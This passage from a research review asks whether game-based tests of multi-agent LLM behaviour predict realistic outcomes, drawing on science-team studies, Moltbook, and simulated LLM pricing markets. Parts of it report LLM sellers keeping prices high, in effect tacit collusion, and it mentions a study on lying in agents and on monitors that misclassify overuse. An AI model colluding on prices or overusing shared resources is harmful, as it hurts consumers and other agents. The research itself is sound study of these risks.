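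The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments are meant to test general theories, not to forecast behaviour in a particular market. He also argued that laboratory results had usually held in the field when researchers deliberately designed the experiment to match it.

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people in London play seven games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. On another day, each participant met one of five staged situations when leaving the laboratory, such as a request to carry boxes, lend a phone or give to charity. Only one of 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which summarises the published version,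 reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests.

However, each situation involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weak relationships. The published article, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), also includes a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which 39.7% of the correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. At that average, a game score explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside the game.

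Games can predict behaviour much better when they resemble the field situation, as Camerer's argument would suggest. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, started with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money with a passive stranger. Choices in this game correlated at 0.21 with later donations to a charity collector on campus. Replacing the stranger with a charity didn't raise the correlation. When players also had to earn the money first, it rose to about 0.58, and when they gave it in person to a collector at the laboratory door, it reached 0.65. This last version was nearly the same situation as the campus donation it was used to predict. None of the changes improved predictions of who would show interest in volunteering.

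Part of the difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading journals and found that they linked the games to 46 field settings, including tipping, taxation and relations between couples. If a game fails to predict behaviour in one setting, its defenders can therefore say it was meant to predict behaviour in another.

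Some of these problems are smaller for AI agents. A developer can test the same model it will deploy, whereas economists often study students to learn about other people. But games also restrict what players can do, and this is a bigger problem for agents with tools.

### Forty-one models in games and in science teams

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports the most direct test with language models. The researchers ran 41 models with downloadable weights, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six games. By default, two groups of five agents played together, and each model played each game 50 times. Three of the six games were versions of the common pool, collective risk and public goods games. In the public goods version, agents could give to their own group or to a pot for both groups.

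- In the weakest-link game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 10. It earns twice the lowest effort among all ten agents, minus its own effort.
- A second common pool game also lets agents pay to fine members of their own group.
- In the O-Ring game, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, each agent draws up to 10 units from a shared pool to improve its own work. A group's output is the product of its members' quality, so one very poor worker ruins it.

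The same models then analysed data in four teams of two or three agents, with one model running all the agents. The first team described a dataset, the second modelled it, the third evaluated that model and the fourth wrote a report. The four tasks included detecting faults in industrial sensors and finding biomarkers that predict how patients respond to treatment. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the right answers.

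The agents used tools. Most could run Python code, although the writing team had no code tools, and all could read and write shared files, message other teams and ask them to redo work. Files passed from team to team within a run, but nothing carried over to the next run. The results therefore provide some evidence about agents with tools, but very little about persistent memory.

### How the statistical model works

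Kumar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, grade each report's accuracy, quality and completeness, on scales that run from 0 to 1 in the analysis. A second model's grades correlated strongly with these for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less strongly for accuracy (0.59).

They then linked the games to the reports in two steps. The first step allows for chance in the game scores. If model *i* has an average score of ȳ in game *g*, they treat it as a noisy measurement of a true tendency θ:

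ȳ_ig ~ Normal(θ_ig, SE_ig²),

where SE is the standard error of the average. The second step predicts the grade y of model *i* under condition *k*:

y_ik ~ Normal(α + β·θ_i + γ·x_k + δ·b_i, τ²).

Here x_k describes the condition, such as the task, budget and team size, and b_i the model's general ability. Each β, the quantity of interest, is the change in a grade when a model's score in one game rises by one standard deviation, with everything else in the equation held constant.

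| Higher score in the game means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: more effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: larger contributions | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: more units drawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: more tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Common pool with fines: more tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
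| Public goods: more given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

The game scores seem to carry information about the reports, but the table doesn't show that cooperative models make better teams. Four of the games (all except collective risk and O-Ring) have a clear cooperative direction, and they give twelve coefficients. More cooperative play went with better reports in four of these coefficients and worse reports in seven, and one was unclear.

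Only the O-Ring score is related in the same direction to all three grades. Kumar and colleagues interpret drawing many units as greed, but agents also contribute to their group's output by drawing units. If all ten agents draw 6 units, both groups succeed and each agent earns 14 points. If all draw 10, both groups still succeed but each agent earns only 10. If all draw 5, both groups fail and each agent loses 5. A low average could therefore come from a model that saves resources sensibly or from one that makes its group fail. The score may predict report quality well without measuring greed.

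The two common pool games are nearly the same, but their coefficients for quality are large and have opposite signs. This often happens when two predictors are closely correlated. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both games has a predicted quality only 0.13 higher. Kumar and colleagues suggest that what matters is how a model responds to the threat of fines. That is possible, but testing it directly would require varying sanctions in the science task.

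### General ability and the number of models

A capable model might do well in both the games and the reports, which would make the games look more informative than they are. The equation therefore controls for scores on three benchmarks (for following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics), the model's size and whether it was trained to reason at length. The game scores still predicted the grades, and the O-Ring coefficient of −0.232 was larger in magnitude than any control's. Models that followed instructions better also got higher grades on all three measures.

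The estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the 3,473 observations come from only 41 models, and each model has one score per game. The equation has no term for other differences between models. If one model writes unusually good reports for a reason the benchmarks don't measure, each of its roughly 85 observations still counts as separate evidence that its game scores are linked to good reports.

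If a fifth of the unexplained variation is common to all observations from the same model, the margins of error should be about √(1 + 84 × 0.2), or 4.2, times as wide. The O-Ring results for quality and completeness would still hold, but the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy would not. It would be more convincing to fit the equation to 30 of the models and use it to predict the grades of the other 11.

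### Was the science task a social dilemma?

Each team shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, which was supposed to create the same tension as a common pool, but the budget was rarely tight. At the experiment's token prices, an average run cost less than $0.50 for 39 of the 41 models, and the size of the budget had no clear effect on any of the grades. The agents were also all working on the same report and had no private payoff, so an agent had nothing to gain by using more than its share. This makes the task closer to a coordination problem than to a social dilemma, which may explain why restraint in the common pool games didn't consistently help.

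Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the effect of an intervention transfers from the games to the science task, which is more informative than a correlation between models. They sometimes told agents to reason about what the others were thinking. In the games, this moved behaviour towards the best collective outcome by 3.5% of the distance between that outcome and the selfish one. In the science task, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

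The researchers report that the games cut running time by a median factor of 67 and token use by a median factor of 38, compared with the realistic tasks. The advantage is smaller for single runs, since playing all six games once took 1.5 minutes and one science run took 10.4. About 20 repetitions are enough for a reliable game score, and they take about as long as three science runs. A developer with one task in mind might learn more from three runs of that task. The games make more sense for narrowing down a long list of models, especially if the developer doesn't yet know which tasks the agents will do.

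Even for that purpose, the evidence covers differences between models, not thresholds. Every team used copies of one model, and the researchers never varied the share of selfish agents, so the study can't show whether a composition threshold transfers. The games had 6 to 20 players and the science runs had 8 to 12 agents. Group size had no clear effect in the games, but their range is far too narrow to rule out the effects that Willis and colleagues found between groups of 4 and 64.

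### Safeguards that looked effective because of the test

A more realistic task can also give the wrong answer. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulated hotel bookings in which one copy of a language model played the buyer and another played the seller. The study tested two safeguards together. One blocked questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped the seller from forcing extras into the basic price. The study measured welfare as the value of the booking to the buyer, minus the seller's costs and the value of the buyer's best alternative.

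The first version of the safeguards raised welfare for all three sizes of model. But the conditions also differed in how sellers made offers. Sellers without safeguards had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Sellers with safeguards quoted a basic price and a list of optional extras, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer.

For example, suppose breakfast costs a hotel €15 but is worth only €5 to a particular guest. A seller who doesn't know this may include breakfast in the package, which wastes €10. If breakfast is instead an optional €15 extra, the guest declines it and avoids the waste. Only sellers with safeguards could offer extras, so being able to offer them could have raised welfare even if the safeguards did nothing.

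Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the same offer format and the same choice program in every condition.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain in the first version | Gain with the same format | 95% interval for the second gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the benefit disappeared for the smallest model, and the effect changed sign for the middle one. Chance also affected the results. Zhu and Chang ran each of the four buyers with the largest gains under the 14-billion-parameter model three more times per condition. The buyers' average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Zhu and Chang averaged each buyer's repeated runs before comparing conditions, because repeated runs don't add new buyers. Likewise, repeated observations of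 Kumar and colleagues' 41 models don't add new models.

It was also unclear whether the sellers were trying to make a profit. Average profit was 57.5 with the standard prompt, which described the seller as self-interested, but fell to 33.8 with a prompt that put more pressure on profit. This check used only three buyers, so it doesn't show that such pressure generally lowers profit, but it gives little reason to treat these agents as profit-maximising sellers.

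Zhu and Chang then replaced the sellers with simple programs whose motives they knew. The safeguards lowered welfare by 24.5 when the program maximised profit, but raised it by 18.7 when the program deliberately forced unwanted extras on buyers. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so measuring only the benefit to buyers would have hidden the difference. The researchers consider the first result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive, so they don't conclude that the safeguards fail. Apart from some field data on pricing programs, much of the evidence about agents in markets comes from simulations like this one, where the same mistakes are possible.

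### From one game to another

If game scores reflect a general tendency to cooperate, they should at least predict behaviour in other games. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's study of people, about two-thirds of the correlations between choices in different games were significant. Language models seem less consistent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models that cooperated most did not demand less when they bargained over how to divide a sum.

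A high average can also hide differences in when models cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of rounds overall but always defected in the last of ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. A model's score may not hold for its next version either, so a developer would have to test each new version. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

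The 2024 Concordia contest tested whether agents could cooperate in new situations and with new partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote code to guide the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams practised on five kinds of situation, including haggling over prices, organising a strike and agreeing on which pub to visit. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in some scenarios, while in others a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents.

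The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best, and only five of them clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several participants said their agents had done much better during practice. The test scenarios were variations on the same five situations, with different times, places and numbers of players, so the agents' performance failed to carry over even to fairly similar scenarios. However, Gemma 2 9B was a weak model, and stronger ones might adapt better.

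Manning and Horton had more success in *General Social Agents*, although they predicted people's choices, not how agents behave with each other. They began with a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. They wrote prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched human data. They also tried prompts with no theory behind them, such as personality types or instructions to pick certain numbers. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others.

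Months later, they created a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, agents with theory-based prompts gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as agents without special prompts did, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theoretic solution did. These estimates apply to the whole family but not to games outside it, and every game in the family was inspired by the same request game.

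## Do open agent populations and markets behave as small simulations suggested?

Two kinds of system already in use resemble the small simulations closely enough for a comparison: Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, and the software that sets prices for online shops and petrol stations. Neither is a controlled test, because no experimenter chose which agents would meet or what goals they would have.

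### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topical forums where members post, comment and vote. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed the site's public activity up to 8 February. About 2.6 million accounts had registered by then, but only 38,830 (1.5%) had ever posted.

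The researchers turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar numbers. After the first few days, the average of these lists hardly changed from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from each other. The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because an average over thousands of posts will barely move as long as the mix of authors stays the same, even if no agent reads another's posts.

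The tests on individual agents are more informative. Li and colleagues split each active agent's posts into an earlier and a later half, and found little drift and no movement towards the site's average. They also checked whether agents learned from votes. An agent's next ten posts were no closer to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones, and randomly reshuffling the votes gave the same result. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and found that the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on.

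No lasting leaders emerged either. A few agents stood out each day for the attention they received, but they were different agents on different days. Li and colleagues posted 45 questions asking for influential users or notable posts. Of these, 30 got no reply, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed. With so few replies, this mainly shows that agents seldom answer such questions. The network data also cover only eleven days, during which the number of active agents rose from 19 to a peak of over 23,000, so leaders had little time to emerge.

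### Why the naming games agreed and Moltbook did not

*Got a Secret?* (2026) contrasts the inertia of agents on Moltbook with the quick agreement in controlled experiments such as the naming game. Part of the gap may come from the measurements, since the naming game records a single word, whereas Li and colleagues measured what agents' posts were about overall. Their tests would probably miss an agent that picked up a word from its neighbours but kept writing about the same subjects.

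The two settings also differ in at least five other ways.

| | Naming games | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for matching a partner | Votes on posts, but no points for agreeing |
| Agents | Copies of one model with the same prompt | Various models, with prompts from many owners |
| Memory | Each agent's last few encounters | Varies by agent; no record that all of them share |
| Contact | Both partners see each other's choice | Mostly one-way comments |
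| Human influence | None during the game | Owners can step in at any time |

The missing reward is a plausible explanation, because agents on Moltbook did act alike when there was something to gain. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 356,389 posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total, followed a fixed format for creating units of a home-made digital token. Li and colleagues' data end the day before. They had noticed earlier token posts and concluded that incentives can produce rapid coordination, but they removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times, so their measurements exclude some of the most uniform behaviour on the site. The token posts don't prove that rewards led the agents to act alike, because owners may have told their agents to create tokens.

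Agents can also agree without a reward, as many groups did in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. But those agents all chose between the same two options, and agents on Moltbook rarely face a common question. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) similarly attributes the thin social life on Moltbook to the lack of an outside task for the agents' interaction to serve.

Li and colleagues blame the lack of consensus on the absence of a shared memory. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the naming game reach consensus without one. What individual agents on Moltbook remember is also unclear. Li and colleagues list memory among the agents' features, while Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, write that the agents don't appear to have any explicit memory of their own past. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files written by owners that set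 an agent's beliefs, its posting rules and what it carries over between sessions. Memory probably differs a great deal between agents.

Human influence is hard to measure. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) estimated it from the timing of posts, on the reasoning that an agent posts at regular intervals when it runs on an automatic schedule and at irregular intervals when a person prompts it. Each account's score was the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Accounts with irregular timing were also the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which supports this reading.

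But the shutdown could also distort the scores. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. If it has 20 such intervals and the shutdown counts as a 21st interval, its score rises to 1.4, and it looks human-influenced. Regular timing doesn't show independence either, because the agent may be following its owner's instructions exactly.

Some of the activity is poor evidence of how a society of agents behaves. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Ning Li's data, and a security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. If one owner runs hundreds of agents with similar instructions, their agreement is no evidence that they influenced each other.

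Researchers can't separate these explanations using the public record, because the differences all occur together and the record omits the agents' prompts. An agent that ignores others because its owner fixed its personality looks like one that has no reason to listen. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose turning such properties into settings that researchers can vary. For example, they could run the naming game without points, then with a different prompt for each agent, then with one-way messages, and see which change stops the agents from agreeing.

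### Later studies of Moltbook

Feng and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for the site's first month and came to a partly different conclusion. Of 189 forums with at least 100 posts, 130 had at least one recurring type of post that a language model judged to be a clear norm. Agents also posted more after their most popular post than before it. This increase need not contradict the earlier finding about votes, which concerned what agents wrote about rather than how much. It also doesn't show that votes cause more posting. If attention on the site was greatest in its first days, agents' most popular posts would tend to come early, so most of their other posts would come later even if votes had no effect.

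Token posts seem to explain one apparent conflict between the two studies. Li and colleagues report that 81% of posts received comments, while Feng and colleagues report only 34%. Token posts make up 57% of Feng and colleagues' larger dataset. If none of them received a comment, 80% of the remaining posts did, which is close to Li and colleagues' 81%. Both studies found that exchanges were shallow. In Feng and colleagues' data, only 2.9% of commenting between pairs of agents was mutual.

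*Attraction, Not Adaptation* covers 100 days and 3.1 million posts, which gives conventions much more time to form. Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 of 42 forums and less alike in 8, and the vocabularies of different forums drifted apart. But agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike, even in the forums that converged. Newcomers were already more similar to the forum they joined than to others (0.47 against 0.34), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks on average against 3.4). A forum could therefore develop its own style without any agent changing how it wrote.

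This matters for the critical mass because agents in the naming game can't leave, so a committed minority can win only by converting the others. On an open site, it might also win by attracting like-minded newcomers while others leave, and we couldn't infer how many agents that takes from a threshold for conversion. We can't tell from the study why newcomers chose their forums, though, and the agents' owners may have chosen for them.

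### Programs that learned to charge high prices

In pricing, the simulations came first. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market, mostly in pairs. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, write the update after each period as

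Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)],

where s stands for the last prices, p for the price just chosen, π for the profit it earned and s′ for the resulting situation. The learning rate α sets how far one result changes the estimate, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program tries many random prices at first and fewer as time goes on.

In this market, a unit costs 1 to produce. Two competing sellers should charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, a period of low prices followed as punishment, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues report that the result also held with more sellers, unequal costs and uncertainty.

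One objection is that learning takes too long. Keppo and colleagues, following the same approach, treat training as complete when a program's preferred prices haven't changed for 100,000 periods. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than eleven years just to meet that condition. A seller could train its program in a simulator first, but its success would depend on how well the simulator matched the real market and rivals.

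The high prices may also come from details of the programs. Lee (2026) reviews this literature in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and reports that some researchers found that programs can appear to collude because they stop trying other prices too early, while others found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from what other prices would have earned. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve a method called UCB had settled at competitive prices. Two UCB programs kept prices near the maximum, although UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for punishing a rival. High prices alone are therefore not evidence of the punishment strategy that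 Calvano and colleagues found.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) addresses some of the doubts about realism. It finds that Q-learning programs still keep prices high when demand fluctuates and the sellers can see the changes.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about learning time is much weaker for language models, which can reach high prices within a few dozen periods. Keppo and colleagues simulated sellers using a DeepSeek model. They gave each seller its own past sales and profits and its rivals' past prices, and told it to value future profit. They ran ten simulations for each number of sellers.

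| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | Did not settle within 1,000 |

Prices rose further above the competitive level with a third seller and then fell. A study of two sellers would not have predicted that rise. Some of it may be due to the benchmark, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee calculates that the competitive price is 1.33 with four sellers. A price of 1.80 would be 35% above that, but it is only 22% above the competitive price with two sellers.

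Four sellers can sometimes keep prices high. Lee ran each four-seller market 20 times for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four companies. Profits were scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Markets where all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.79, and those with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.72. Markets with DeepSeek's model reached only 0.24. Those with GPT-5 Nano scored −0.15, mostly because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

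Lee also mixed the models, with two sellers of each in most markets.

| Sellers | Profit score | Average score of the same models in separate markets | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
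| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Averaging the single-model results would have given the wrong answer for most of these markets, but the individual differences are uncertain with 20 runs each, and most are not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of 100 runs with it.

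These sellers also kept prices high in a different way from what Calvano and colleagues found. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their prices fell during the first 30 periods and then almost stopped changing. After that, sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. Prices stayed high mainly because the sellers stopped changing them, with little punishment of undercutting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

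Other kinds of variety among sellers affect prices by different amounts. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets, prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above it when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program lowered the figure to 2–8%, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one left it at 21%.

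Even the same model can produce different prices depending on how the seller uses it. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, sellers that saw the full list of past prices and chose one price each period kept prices high. Sellers that saw a summary and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. As in the cooperation games, how an agent's history is presented can matter as much as the rules.

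### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is about older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour typical of it. Because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

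Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. An early version of the study found that, in areas with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. If the software only helped stations estimate demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude in a 2023 article on the study that the software may have softened competition.

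The effect therefore has the same direction as in the simulations. The data can't confirm that the mechanism is the same, because several others would also raise margins when both stations adopt pricing software. The software's designers may have programmed it to match rivals' prices quickly, so that cutting prices no longer wins customers. If both stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier's design could have coordinated their prices. Or each program may have stopped trying low prices too early, as in some of the simulations. Keppo and colleagues suggest that margins rose only with joint adoption because programs of the same kind coordinate more easily, but two stations that both adopt software may use different kinds.

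To test for the punishment that Calvano and colleagues describe, researchers would need to observe how one station responds when another cuts its price for no outside reason. A short price war followed by a gradual return to high prices at both stations would support the simulated mechanism. Researchers would still need records from the software to tell whether the programs had learned this response or came with it. They can't yet take even the first step for language-model sellers because, as Keppo and colleagues note, companies have started using them too recently for public data on their prices to exist at any scale.

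## What evidence would show that a threshold holds with tools and persistent memory?

Researchers can change one difference at a time in an experiment, but they could not do so with Moltbook or the German petrol stations, which differed from the simulations in several ways at once. The rest of this section describes an invented experiment from its first prediction to its conclusion, along with real studies that have carried out parts of such a design.

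Twenty agents share a pool of computing credits that renews by one credit per agent per round. Each round, the agents see the last five rounds and pick from a menu of amounts to take. Agents with a cooperative prompt take 0.8 credits per round, and agents with a selfish prompt take 1.3. If more than 40% of the agents are selfish, average demand exceeds one credit and the pool runs out. An operator wants to let selfish agents make up 30% of a system of 200 agents with tools and persistent notes, and asks whether the 40% threshold still holds.

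### A prediction that can fail

Before the first run, the experimenter writes down the predicted threshold (40%), the grade of transfer claimed (here, that the number itself carries over) and the tolerated error (5 points either way). The tolerance should depend on the decision the result will inform. A threshold of 35% would still leave the operator some margin above 30%, but one of 31% would leave almost none. The experimenter also defines collapse beforehand, for example as an empty pool at any time in 50 rounds, and lists the results that would leave the question open.

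Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, shows why that last item matters. Twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One paid a bonus γ for doing what the controller wanted, and another paid the highest competing reward, 12g. A theory predicted that the population's average distance from the controller's target would change smoothly, in proportion to Vg/γ, where V measures how spread out the agents are. Before the runs, Qian published the acceptable results and a rule that the verdict would be "cannot answer" unless V reached 5.31 in at least six of nine conditions. V never rose above 4.85 in 72 runs, so that was the verdict. Without the rule, it would have been tempting to call the theory refuted or to relax the requirement.

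The populations changed abruptly rather than gradually. Whenever γ exceeded 12g, all 20 agents settled on the target in all eight runs of the condition.

The plan was careful, but its second test needed an estimate of noise from the conditions that met the requirement for V, and no condition met it. Running the analysis on made-up data first, including strange data, would probably have exposed the problem. Qian also spent $8.76 on a pilot to check that the agents responded to each incentive. The pilot for the credit pool would check that selfish prompts raise requests in every condition.

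### Eight conditions

Comparing the small game with the full system would show whether the threshold moved, but not why. Testing every combination of two population sizes, two kinds of memory and two ways of acting would require eight conditions. According to EGAP's guide, this factorial design, which assigns each factor independently, can give especially compelling evidence about what changes an effect.

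Tools and memory also need to be tested together because their effects may not be additive. For example, notes might make cooperative agents a little greedier because they remember being short of credits, while tools might let selfish agents take more.

| Condition | Cooperative agents take | Selfish agents take | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | 0.8 | 1.3 | 40% |
| With notes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 25% |
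| With tools | 0.8 | 1.8 | 20% |
| With notes and tools | 0.9 | 1.8 | 11% |

Notes lower the threshold by 15 points and tools lower it by 20, so adding the two predicts a threshold of 5%. The actual threshold is 11%, even though notes and tools each change the agents' requests by the same amount whether agents have one or both. Real agents could also use the two together, for example by finding a way to claim credits twice and saving the method in their notes.

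Testing tools, memory and population size separately takes some care. An agent that can edit files can keep notes even when the experimenter has switched memory off, so the tools-only condition has to erase files between sessions. Tool descriptions also lengthen the prompt, so agents without useful tools should get descriptions of tools that can't affect the pool. Persistent notes grow with the length of the run. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* left out unlimited memory because it would have mixed up the effects of memory and run length. Keeping one credit per agent means that each agent's effect on the pool shrinks as the population grows, so the experimenter has to specify whether the credits per agent or each agent's effect will stay constant.

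Few experiments with agents have enough runs to show whether a threshold holds. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) crossed four features of a sustainability game, including a memory of reputations, but ran each combination only once, as a preliminary exploration, so any apparent interaction between features could be chance. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* planned 20 runs for each of 24 combinations of network and memory length. With 20 runs, a success rate has a standard error of up to about 11 percentage points, so the difference between two combinations could be off by about 31 points in either direction.

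### Checking incentives and actions

In every row of the table above, the pool runs dry at the same average demand. Tools halve the share of selfish agents needed to reach that demand because each selfish agent takes more. The experiment should therefore report the threshold both as a share of selfish agents and as a ratio of demand to renewal, since the ratio might transfer even when the share does not. The ratio was what mattered in the electricity game by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

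To check the incentives, the experimenter can add a scripted agent that takes one extra credit per round, and measure how much it gains and the others lose in each condition. If it gains less when it has to use tools, perhaps because commands fail or wait in a queue, then the payoffs have changed as well as the way agents act.

Errors in classifying agents' actions can also create a false difference between settings. Suppose 40% of agents overuse the pool, and a program that reads the logs catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 39% of agents. If it catches only 70% of overusers when they act through tools, it flags 31%, although behaviour is the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a correction for such errors can fail when the error rates differ between settings. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes comparing inexpensive grades with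 trusted ones in each new setting and testing whether the average error is zero. Vaid used language models that were not told the experimental condition to check every flagged submission and a random tenth of the unflagged ones. Only 78% of the flags in the first experiment were correct, but at least 99% were correct after the detector was revised.

The test also needs a rule for missing or unreadable answers. In Qian's first attempt at a market experiment, the software could read only 36% of the agents' responses and replaced the rest with evenly spread bets. The apparent movements of wealth came from those replacements. A planned check caught this, and Qian fixed the output format and repeated the affected runs. Agents with tools may fail to give a readable answer more often than agents that choose from a menu, and recording those failures as "take nothing" would make them look restrained.

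### Locating the threshold

Testing only the predicted value can't locate a threshold. If a population of 200 agents collapses when 40% of its members are selfish, the threshold could be 40% or any lower value, such as 11%. The experimenter should first test from 0% to 100% in coarse steps, then run new populations at closely spaced values around the point where the outcome changes. The plan should state the rule for choosing those values.

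Passaro and colleagues searched for their critical masses using fewer simulations than a fixed grid would need. They ran 200 simulated populations at one share of committed agents, raised or lowered the share depending on whether at least half of the populations flipped, and repeated this until they had located the threshold to within one percentage point. This works if more committed agents always make a flip more likely. A fixed grid is safer when the chance of a flip might rise and then fall as the share grows.

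Most runs should be near the threshold, since outcomes vary most there. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 full populations at each of up to 12 starting shares. The standard error of the average cascade was typically 0.1 percentage points, but it reached 4 points where cascades began to take off. In one of Qian's conditions near the boundary, seven of eight populations ended up 10 or more positions from the target, and the eighth ended up almost exactly on it. The same incentives can lead to either outcome, which isn't visible from the average distance of 10.6. For such systems it makes more sense to define the threshold as the value at which half the populations collapse, or as the average value at which they tip.

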